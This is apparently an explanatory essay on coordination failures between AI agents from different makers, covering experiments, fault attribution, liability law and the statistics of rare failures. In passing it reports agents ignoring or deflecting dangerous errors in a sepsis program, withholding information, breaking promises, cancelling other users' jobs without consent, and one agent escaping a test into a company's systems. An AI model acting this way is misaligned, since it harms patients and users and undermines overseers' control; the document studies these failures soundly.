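Researchers usually compare two scores. Self-play is how well an agent does with a copy of itself, or with a partner it trained beside. Cross-play is how well it does with a partner that someone else built. These invented scores, out of 10, are for agents from three makers on a joint task:

| | With A's agent | With B's agent | With C's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's agent** | 9 | 3 | 6 |
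| **B's agent** | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| **C's agent** | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, average 9 and the cross-play scores average 4, a gap of 5 points. If next year's agents all scored 10 with their own copies but still averaged 4 with other makers' agents, each maker would see progress in its own tests, even though coordination between different makers' agents would not have improved. The gap would have grown to 6, but only because self-play improved, so the cross-play score matters as well as the gap.

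Many experiments measure a different loss by comparing one agent doing a whole job with two copies of it splitting the same job. If a single agent scored 10 on the task above, splitting the work between copies would lower the score by 1 point on average. Pairing agents from different makers would lower it by 5 more, so a study that used only copies would miss most of the loss.

Average scores can also hide occasional total failures. A pair of agents that always scores 8 has the same average as a pair that scores 10 four times in five and 0 the rest of the time, but the second pair would be a worse choice for running a pharmacy, where a single failure could seriously harm a patient.

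### Strangers who can't talk

The clearest cross-play results come from the signalling game that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost, which Hayler and colleagues call Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which from behind a wall. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, for no penalty, or remove the wall, for a 5-point penalty. Either player can also quit for a point or less.

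If Alice thinks Bob will read the light as she intends with probability *p*, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only when *p* is above three-quarters. With a stranger, "on" could as easily mean dog as cat, so *p* is about one half, the signal is worth about 0, and Alice should remove the wall.

Hayler and colleagues asked five models from five companies to write programs that play both roles, and told them that their programs would play with other models' programs. Programs averaged 9.75 when playing with themselves but −0.51 when playing with programs from other companies' models, and 51 per cent of these cross-company games ended at zero or below. Many programs matched the animals to the lights in order, but some put "on" first and others "off", because they treated the two as 1 and 0. Even two programs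 written separately by the same model averaged only 2.41, although that figure comes from just three pairs per model.

Newer models did not reliably do better when they played the game directly, one move at a time. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so only 6 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74 per cent of the time. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B made the safe choice, while the company's far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking kept signalling. More reasoning could also make smaller models do worse, because they wrongly concluded that a shared convention existed.

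A written rule improved coordination more than a newer model did. The researchers told every agent to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well mean the opposite. With this rule, all 16 pairings of four models, including each model with itself, scored 5 in every game. The programs' cross-play average rose from −0.51 to 4.46. One company could get much of this benefit alone, since an Alice who removes the wall scores 5 with any sensible Bob.

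The same rule lowered scores in a ten-round version, where players had time to build a convention from experience. With the rule, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played safe in every round and averaged 50 points, compared with about 83 without it. Hayler and colleagues consider too much caution better than too much confidence. That seems right for medicine orders, but agents that deal with each other every day would lose a lot by always playing safe.

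Agents also do better when they can react. A 2024 video showed two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues built a simple version of this problem, a tunnel with one narrow square. Copies of GPT-5.2 choosing one move at a time failed in only 2 per cent of runs. Pairs of programs written in advance by different makers took about 22 turns on average, compared with 11 when a program was paired with a copy of itself.

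### Partners who can talk

The best evidence for the optimists comes from tasks where agents can hold a conversation. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve. Each half of a puzzle went to a different copy of the same model, and the two copies could exchange messages. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half compared with working alone. The drop was steadily smaller for more capable models, but even the best models did worse than they had alone.

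Mixing models lowered scores less than the Cat & Dog results would suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, and two copies of OpenAI's much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A mixed pair scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. Pairs that combined nano with GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 0.71 and 0.76. A strong model can apparently make up for much of its partner's weakness.

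Other studies also found that mixed teams need not fail. In the cooperative card game *Hanabi*, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older game-playing programs did far worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. But the strongest language models still average around 15, and Hayler and colleagues note that experienced human players score over 20. *TeamBench* (2026) gave agents separate roles, enforced by software permissions. A team from several providers matched the best single-provider team at about half the cost. The fixed roles probably helped, since the agents didn't have to work out who should do what.

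*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. Pairs of agents had to agree on every move through a maze, with a different half of it hidden from each agent. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Larger models and those that reason before answering tended to do better, but xAI's Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 Mini. Some pairs from different makers did worse than either model did with its own copy, and a few did better. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and its weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style.

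Tasks closer to ordinary work give the optimists less support. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigned two agents different features of the same software. The features were compatible but required changes to overlapping code. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of copies of the same model averaged 6.2 per cent on the hardest setting of a long game, while a human pilot reached 22.1 per cent within the first 455 of 10,000 steps.

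Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested AI agents in a setting that removed almost every difficulty except the need to help. The agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by helping a teammate. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. This is a problem for the theory of common-interest settings, which assumes that agents with the same goal will act on it. Writing the same goal into two agents' instructions does not ensure that they will pursue it equally well.

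### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Copies of one model can also fail because they think alike. The hospital's two agents needed to do different things about the saline, and *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studies a larger version of that problem. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running on OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently, but had no effect on agents running on Anthropic's Haiku, which all kept choosing the same option.

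Responsibility can be lost in a similar way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals. Either one agent built the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

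More capable models did not consistently lose less performance when working in teams. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by one agent working alone. The drop was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17.

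Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Three behaviours (testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it) explained about 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

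A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat on the sepsis task, but it was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also didn't close it. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written statement of the safety requirements, which moved the agents towards more cautious choices.

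These teams had one principal and one set of goals, so their failure to check the whole program counts as miscoordination. But part of the measured gap reflects a different tradeoff between safety and cost, because programs that treated fewer patients also saved money. The study also used only Claude models and did not test two companies' agents working on a shared project. Such agents might deflect more, or they might trust each other less and check more.

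### A separate agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents with different principals. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for a software release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. The separate agents did worse in all four. These are the results for teams running on Claude Opus 5 whose agents could exchange messages:

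| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Release queue | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

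The users had different goals and too few resources to meet them all, so this is a mixed-motive setting, and most of the lost value counts as loss from conflict in the broad sense. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did.

But a coordinator has no rival to outbid and no partner to misread, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from each kind of failure. The remedies give a better idea. In the release queue, agents that knew the manager's order of priorities came close to the best possible result, which suggests that they had lacked a common rule more than a willingness to give way. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above its coordinator's, when it was told not to put urgent patients off with a later date, to act on what other callers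 reported and to book before ending the call. This suggests that the earlier failures came less from conflict between patients than from agents not following through.

The main experiments differ in what they can show about miscoordination:

| Study | Partners | Could they talk? | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayler and colleagues | Copies and different makers | No, apart from moves in the game | Miscoordination |
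| Sun and colleagues | Copies and some different makers | Yes | Miscoordination |
| Davidson and colleagues | Copies and different makers | Yes | Miscoordination |
| Khatua and colleagues | Copies | Yes | Miscoordination |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Copies | In some versions | Miscoordination, mixed with a choice between safety and cost |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Copies serving different users | In some versions | Conflict, mixed with miscoordination |

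Only three of the six studies tested agents from different makers together, and those three used only games and puzzles. None of the six measured how often commercial agents fail when working together in ordinary use.

### What talking requires

In theory, one agent can settle a common-interest problem by announcing its plan. These experiments suggest that an announcement works only under certain conditions.

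Agents can't settle a difference in conventions unless they know it exists, and an agent that considers its own convention natural has no reason to mention it. In one of the mazes that Davidson and colleagues describe, two copies of Grok 3 used pairs of numbers for positions. One gave the row first, and the other took the first number to be the column. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so the two seemed to agree until they discussed a square in between. Both agents wanted the same route and their messages arrived intact, but they meant different squares by "(1, 2)".

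Better models are more likely to prevent misunderstandings between agents. When o3 opened a conversation, it explained its coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing information. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it. Prompts can teach some of these habits. Sun and colleagues told agents to state only what they knew, ask specific questions, combine both views and recheck the answer, which recovered about 38 per cent of the performance lost by splitting the puzzle between agents. General progress in AI will probably help most with this kind of communication.

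An agent also has to read a message before it acts, however well the message is written. In at least 94 per cent of the shared orders and bookings, the special request went to the agent that eventually placed the order. But that agent had seen the message by the time it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the check.

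Finally, agents have to do what they said they would, but Khatua and colleagues found agents breaking explicit promises and ignoring the places where they had agreed to connect their code. Even when two agents agree to edit different lines, their features may not work together. In the study, messages between agents reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate.

Messaging each other can even make agents less successful. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that shared notes and a calendar but couldn't message each other succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for those that could.

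Many of the remedies that worked in these experiments were simple, such as a shared rule, a named lead or a check before purchase, but they depended on someone having authority over every agent involved. A hospital can name a lead among the agents it runs, and a booking platform can make every agent read its messages before it pays. When agents from different companies interact and nobody has that authority, a more capable agent can propose a rule or offer to lead, but it can't make the others accept.

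## Can anyone tell which company's agent caused a joint failure?

Companies have to discover that they lack a common rule before they can adopt one. After a failure between two companies' agents, someone has to work out what went wrong and whose agent should change, and the records may not be enough to answer either question.

Suppose a clinic buys vaccines through one company's agent, and a wholesaler sells them through another's. On Monday the clinic's agent asks for 200 doses on Tuesday. The wholesaler's agent offers a Tuesday delivery and holds it until 5 p.m. The clinic's agent then finds that Wednesday suits the nurses better and orders 200 doses for Wednesday. Both deliveries arrive, the clinic's refrigerator has room for only one, and 200 doses spoil. The two agents' logs for Monday look like this:

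| Time | Clinic's log | Wholesaler's log |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Asked for 200 doses on Tuesday | Received request for Tuesday |
| 9:01 | Received Tuesday offer, held until 5 p.m. | Made Tuesday offer, held until 5 p.m. |
| 11:00 | Ordered 200 doses for Wednesday | Accepted order for Wednesday |
| 17:00 | Tuesday offer lapsed, as we did not accept it | Tuesday order confirmed, as customer did not cancel |

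The logs differ only in the last line, where the clinic's agent treats silence as a refusal and the wholesaler's agent treats it as consent. Each agent followed its own rule correctly, so an engineer who reads only one log finds nothing to fix. The engineer would have to compare both logs to see the conflict, but neither company normally has the other's.

### Two causes and no culprit

Even an investigator with both logs would struggle to say which agent was at fault. The usual test is whether the failure would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Here the clinic's agent could have cancelled Tuesday, and the wholesaler's agent could have asked for confirmation. Either step would have saved the vaccines, so by this test both agents caused the failure. But the companies shouldn't both switch rules, because the clinic's agent would then stay silent when it wanted a delivery, the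 wholesaler's agent would let the offer lapse, and no vaccines would arrive.

Researchers who study failure attribution, the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure, usually add a rule for breaking such ties. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Under that rule, the wholesaler's agent is responsible because its ambiguous offer came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Under their rule, the same logs would make the clinic's agent responsible if it was supposed to check for duplicate orders.

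*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots, grades responsibility from 0 to 1 instead of choosing between the companies. In the simplest cases, the grade is 1 divided by the smallest number of actions that would have had to change to prevent the harm. One change by either company would have prevented the double delivery, so each company gets a grade of 1. If two agents had each sent an order big enough to overfill the refrigerator by itself, both orders would have had to change, and each agent would get one half. The grades don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be used directly to divide a bill.

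Du and Chen also separate causing harm from being culpable. They find a company culpable only if its agent broke a duty the parties had registered beforehand. Both companies caused the loss, but neither is culpable because nobody had registered a duty about silence. That seems fair, but it gives nobody the job of preventing another double delivery.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from several individually reasonable actions. It distinguishes this from cases where the record is incomplete and cases where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. Better record-keeping can help in those two cases, but it can't identify a single culprit when causation is diffuse, because there isn't one.

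### How well AI can find a cause

Many failures have a main cause, but finding it by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. On the same task, the best language-model method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step at fault was right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

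Models have improved a good deal since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave recent models the same kind of logs with simple instructions. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method that traces how an error spreads from step to step, then asks whether correcting a suspect step would have rescued the task. These are the percentages of correct answers, with random guessing for comparison:

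| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Liao and colleagues' method, using GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The long logs average only 29 steps, yet the best model misses the decisive step in about three out of five. Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with tests on just 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Models may also contain information about the failure that their answers leave out. A simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the internal activity of a small Qwen model found the right step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, while the model's own answers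 found it in at most 14.3 per cent.

Part of the apparent weakness may come from the scoring. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 failures independently, and the experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. Models that answered several times found many of the experts' explanations. Having several explanations is useful to an engineer, who can try several repairs, but less useful to a court that has to decide who pays.

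Larger datasets don't remove this difficulty. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This gives every failure a known cause, but it leaves out cases like the vaccine order, where neither agent made an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is already nearly perfect on runs with only one agent, so the remaining difficulty is mostly with groups. *AgentEval* (2026) tested attribution in workflows with many steps and found that 41 per cent of the wrong attributions came from cases where independent failures met at one step.

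Failures with several interacting causes may be common. MAST, a 2025 dataset, labels 1,600 runs with 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. Du and Chen cite it as evidence that much of the problem comes from coordination between agents rather than from any one model. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also allows several labels for each failure because causes can interact.

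### When each company has half the record

Investigators in most of these studies could see what every agent had said. But a company whose agent clashes with a competitor's can usually see only the messages it received from the other agent, not the instructions or data that led the other agent to send them.

Chen and colleagues tested how well a model could trace failures with and without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. With full records of 220 failures, the model identified the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent. Without the inputs and description, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone. Being able to rerun the system raised the share of correctly identified steps to 33 per cent, but a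 company can't rerun a competitor's agent without the competitor's help.

Combining the agents' records can make it much easier to identify which one caused a failure. In simulated tasks with one planted culprit, *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that linked evidence from all the agents scored 95.5 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for the protocols' own logs.

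Long logs also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files from both environments, and they found evidence on each pass that they had missed on earlier ones. Raj and colleagues also found that repeatedly telling Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it hadn't yet read raised its score on 50 very long logs from 0.471 to 0.608, out of 1. On short logs, the same prompting often led models to abandon correct answers.

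The two companies may not even agree on what happened. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the example of two systems that disagree on whether a shipment took place, and recommends marking such a case as contested instead of forcing a verdict.

### A repair that neither company makes

Suppose the companies do find the mismatch. One of them can repair it by changing its agent's rule at a cost of 6. The repair would prevent losses of 10, which the companies share equally:

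| | Pays | Saves | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that makes the repair | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Other company | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Both together | 6 | 10 | +4 |

Neither company makes the repair, because the one that did would lose 1, even though the pair would gain 4. The problem gets worse with more companies. If the repair saved each of twelve companies 5, it would be worth 60 in total, but no company would pay 6 for it alone. The companies have a mixed-motive problem even if their agents have exactly the same goal, because each company wants the repair without having to pay for it.

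The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members divide everything they earn together, when nobody can observe how much effort each member made. For members to work as hard as is best for the team, each would have to receive the full value of any extra output. But two members can't both receive all of it, so at least one of them does too little.

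Holmström's remedy is an outsider who can take money out of the team when results are poor. A shared customer could do this. If the clinic charged both companies 10 for every loss of 10, each company would save 10 by making a repair that costs 6. But the clinic would then make a profit of 10 on each failure, which would give it a reason not to prevent failures. Each company might also wait for the other to act. In the equilibrium where both companies choose at random, each makes the repair with probability 0.4, and there is a 36 per cent chance that neither does. It would be simpler for the clinic to name one company in advance and charge only that one. The named company would spend 6 to save 10, and it could ask for a higher price in the contract.

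The companies could also agree that one will pay the other to make the repair. The paying company can often check a software change, unlike the effort in Holmström's model. Any payment between 1 and 5 leaves both better off. As with compatibility, this is easier for regular trading partners than for companies whose agents meet only once, since negotiating could easily cost more than the 4 they would gain together.

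A contract that makes the company at fault pay the whole loss works only if investigators can identify that company. If they name the right one with probability *q*, a careless company expects to pay 10*q*, so it will spend 6 on prevention only if *q* is above 0.6. Choosing the company by coin toss would give it the same incentive as splitting the loss equally. The best models in the table name the right agent more than 60 per cent of the time, but they could see every agent's messages.

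### How the law divides the bill

Courts have long dealt with injuries caused by several people. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, which can then seek a contribution from the others. Suppose a patient suffers a loss of 100 because two agents clashed, and a court finds one maker 70 per cent responsible and the other 30 per cent. If the first maker is bankrupt, the second pays all 100. Where each party owes only its own share, as in many American states, the patient would get 30. Joint and several liability spares victims from working out each company's share, but they still have to show that the company they sue is at least partly responsible.

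The victim may share the blame. If the clinic's staff ignored a message confirming both deliveries, most courts would reduce the clinic's damages to reflect that fault. In a few American states, a victim's carelessness can still defeat a negligence claim entirely.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it, which for an AI agent can include other companies' agents. If both makers are liable for the same harm, they are jointly and severally liable,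 so the victim can claim full compensation from either. A maker also can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the harm.

The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs, once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

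An injured patient could claim compensation under these rules, but the clinic couldn't use them to recover the cost of its vaccines. The directive covers injuries to people, damage to their property unless they use it only for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A business that loses money has to rely on its contracts or on national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

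Compensation doesn't guarantee a repair, either. If a court makes each company pay half of a loss of 10, neither gains by spending 6 to prevent it, because each would save only 5. A clear duty gives a stronger incentive. If the law or a contract requires sellers' agents to get an explicit yes before they ship anything, a wholesaler that ignores the rule faces the full 10. The duty can fall on whichever company can prevent the failure most cheaply, even if that company isn't to blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this company the cheapest cost avoider. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest assigning responsibility in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

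### Identifiers and shared logs

No matter who has to pay for a joint failure or fix it, somebody must first know whose agent was involved. Reid and colleagues propose giving each agent a lasting identifier that any partner could check and that links the agent to an accountable person or organisation. Each company would also sign the records of its own agents' actions, using a code that only it can produce but anyone can verify. The companies could then combine their records into a shared log that shows whether anyone has altered it. A signature proves that a company vouched for a record, but the record could still be false.

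An identifier may need to cover more than one agent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an agent directing others can see only part of their reasoning, while those agents lack the wider context. Investigators would therefore need to trace a task through every agent that handled part of it and the people who designed and ran those agents. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead builds traces into the text that agents produce, so that investigators can recover its origin even without a full log.

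In Audita, each message also cites the earlier messages that led to it. The wholesaler's Tuesday confirmation would have had only the wholesaler's own offer to cite, which would have shown at once that the clinic never replied. But Du and Chen's system can't detect influences outside the recorded channel, such as a phone call between two employees. It can replay an incident exactly only if the companies have kept the same model versions and settings. For commercial models that run on a provider's servers, it can provide only statistical evidence.

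Privacy is a serious objection to giving agents traceable identifiers. If a person's shopping agent carried the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records and learn what that person buys, including medicines. Agents could instead show a different identifier to each partner, while a registry recorded who owned each agent and disclosed it only after an incident. That would limit tracking by shops, but the registry would be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

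Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A purchasing agent's log might reveal the highest price its owner would pay, and its instructions might show a competitor how it works. But investigators need these inputs most, since accuracy fell sharply when Chen and colleagues removed them. As a compromise, each company could keep its own log and publish only a short digital fingerprint of it. After a failure, a neutral investigator could examine both logs in confidence and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had changed them. Sharing less can also work for some purposes. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

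Some of the most useful information isn't secret. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents restate the terms of a deal before either commits to it. If the agents had done this at 5 p.m. on Monday, the clinic's agent would have listed one delivery and the wholesaler's agent two. Neither company would have had to reveal its instructions, and the clinic could have cancelled the extra delivery before the van left.

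## Which failures are too rare to be corrected by experience?

A clinic that has lost 200 doses of vaccine will probably insist on such a check before it orders again, but this kind of correction requires a failure to happen first. Some failures are so rare that two companies' agents could deal with each other for years without one, and nobody would see a reason to add a check. The long record without failures would also look like evidence of safety, so it matters how much evidence it provides.

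### How much a clean record proves

Suppose two agents fail together with probability *p* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This drops to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* encounters without a failure, an observer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

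| Encounters without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures at that rate in the next million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

Two popular agents might meet 3 million times within weeks, but those encounters would only show how that pair behaves. If ten companies each have four versions of their agent in use, there are 45 pairs of companies and 16 pairs of versions for each, or 720 pairs of versions in all. At 3 million encounters per pair, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million for every pair would take about 2.2 billion encounters.

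Every update restarts part of the count, because the new version has 36 possible partners from other companies and needs 108 million new encounters with them. If each company released a new version every three months, the new pairs would need 4.3 billion encounters a year.

Some pairs would also meet far more often than others. If agents from different companies had 10 million encounters a day, a pair that accounted for one in 100,000 of them would meet 100 times a day. That pair would need 82 years to reach 3 million encounters, and neither version would still be in use by then. Even if every pair failed on average once in a million encounters, about 36 of the 720 would get through 3 million without a failure by chance.

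Critch, who studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction, asks how reliable each operation has to be. To be just 55 per cent sure that a million operations will all be safe, one has to be 99.99994 per cent sure of each, on average. That allows about six failures in 10 million, and it would take 5 million clean encounters to show that a pair of agents was this reliable. Critch also asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times because it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting. Critch's point is that the setting usually changes, but even if it stayed the same, a thousand clean trials would be compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in the next million, by the rule of three.

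These figures apply to confidence that comes from experience alone. An engineer who understands why two agents work together can be confident much sooner, provided the explanation is right and covers unusual cases. For example, if the makers of two hospital robots both program them to let the one coming out of a doorway go first, it doesn't take 3 million trials to know that the robots will get through without blocking each other.

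### When companies can combine their records

The 2.2 billion total assumes that one pair's record can't be used to estimate another pair's failure rate. If all 720 pairs had the same failure rate, companies could combine their records, and 3 million encounters would be enough for all of them. Assuming the same rate is reasonable when the risk comes from something every pair shares, such as the protocol that carries their messages. It is also reasonable after a small update that doesn't change an agent's usual behavior, so most of the old record still applies.

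But a combined record shows only the average failure rate. Suppose one pair of systems accounts for a thousandth of all encounters. In a record of 3 million encounters without a failure, that pair will have met only about 3,000 times, so it could still fail as often as once in 1,000 encounters. An average can easily miss miscoordination in this way, because miscoordination depends on which systems meet. Similarly, a British driver and a French driver may both have clean records, but combining those records wouldn't show what happens when they meet with each driving on the side of the road used at home.

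Companies could instead group their agents by the conventions they follow. The agents in the vaccine case differed over what silence meant. If every agent takes silence as either refusal or consent, there are only three kinds of pair: both take it as refusal, both take it as consent, or they differ. Nine million encounters would then cover all 720 pairs, and the mixed pairs would fail so quickly that far fewer would be enough. This works only for conventions that somebody has thought to check, and the clinic and the wholesaler hadn't thought of this one.

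A common standard would also reduce the amount of testing. If companies tested each of the 40 versions against one reference agent, they would need 120 million encounters at the start and 3 million for each update. But the test would be of little use if two agents could both pass it and still clash.

### No disaster so far

Some people think researchers should wait for evidence of a catastrophic coordination failure before they change course, because AI has not caused one so far. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection to their argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They think that developers train AI as though the rest of the world stood still, and that the resulting systems will cooperate badly once people and other agents adapt to them.

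Trivedi and colleagues dispute the record itself, citing social media algorithms that increased political polarisation and pricing programs that learned to charge high prices without any explicit agreement. These are real harms but poor examples of miscoordination. The pricing programs coordinated successfully with each other, at their customers' expense. The examples therefore don't address the doubt that agents with the same goal will cause a disaster.

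Their other replies are stronger. One is that the clean record may reflect how little time has passed and how limited today's systems are. Rival companies' agents have had common protocols for dealing with each other only since 2025. By the rule of three, two years without a disaster are compatible with as many as three disasters every two years. Two clean years would happen 82 per cent of the time if the true rate were one disaster in ten years, and 98 per cent of the time if it were one in a hundred years, so the record so far barely helps to tell these two rates apart.

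The objection is stronger if one counts encounters instead of years, because agents may meet very often. Even then, a record without disasters is little reassurance if use is growing fast. If agents have ten times as many encounters in the next few years as they have had so far, that record is compatible with up to 30 disasters in that time, however many encounters there have been.

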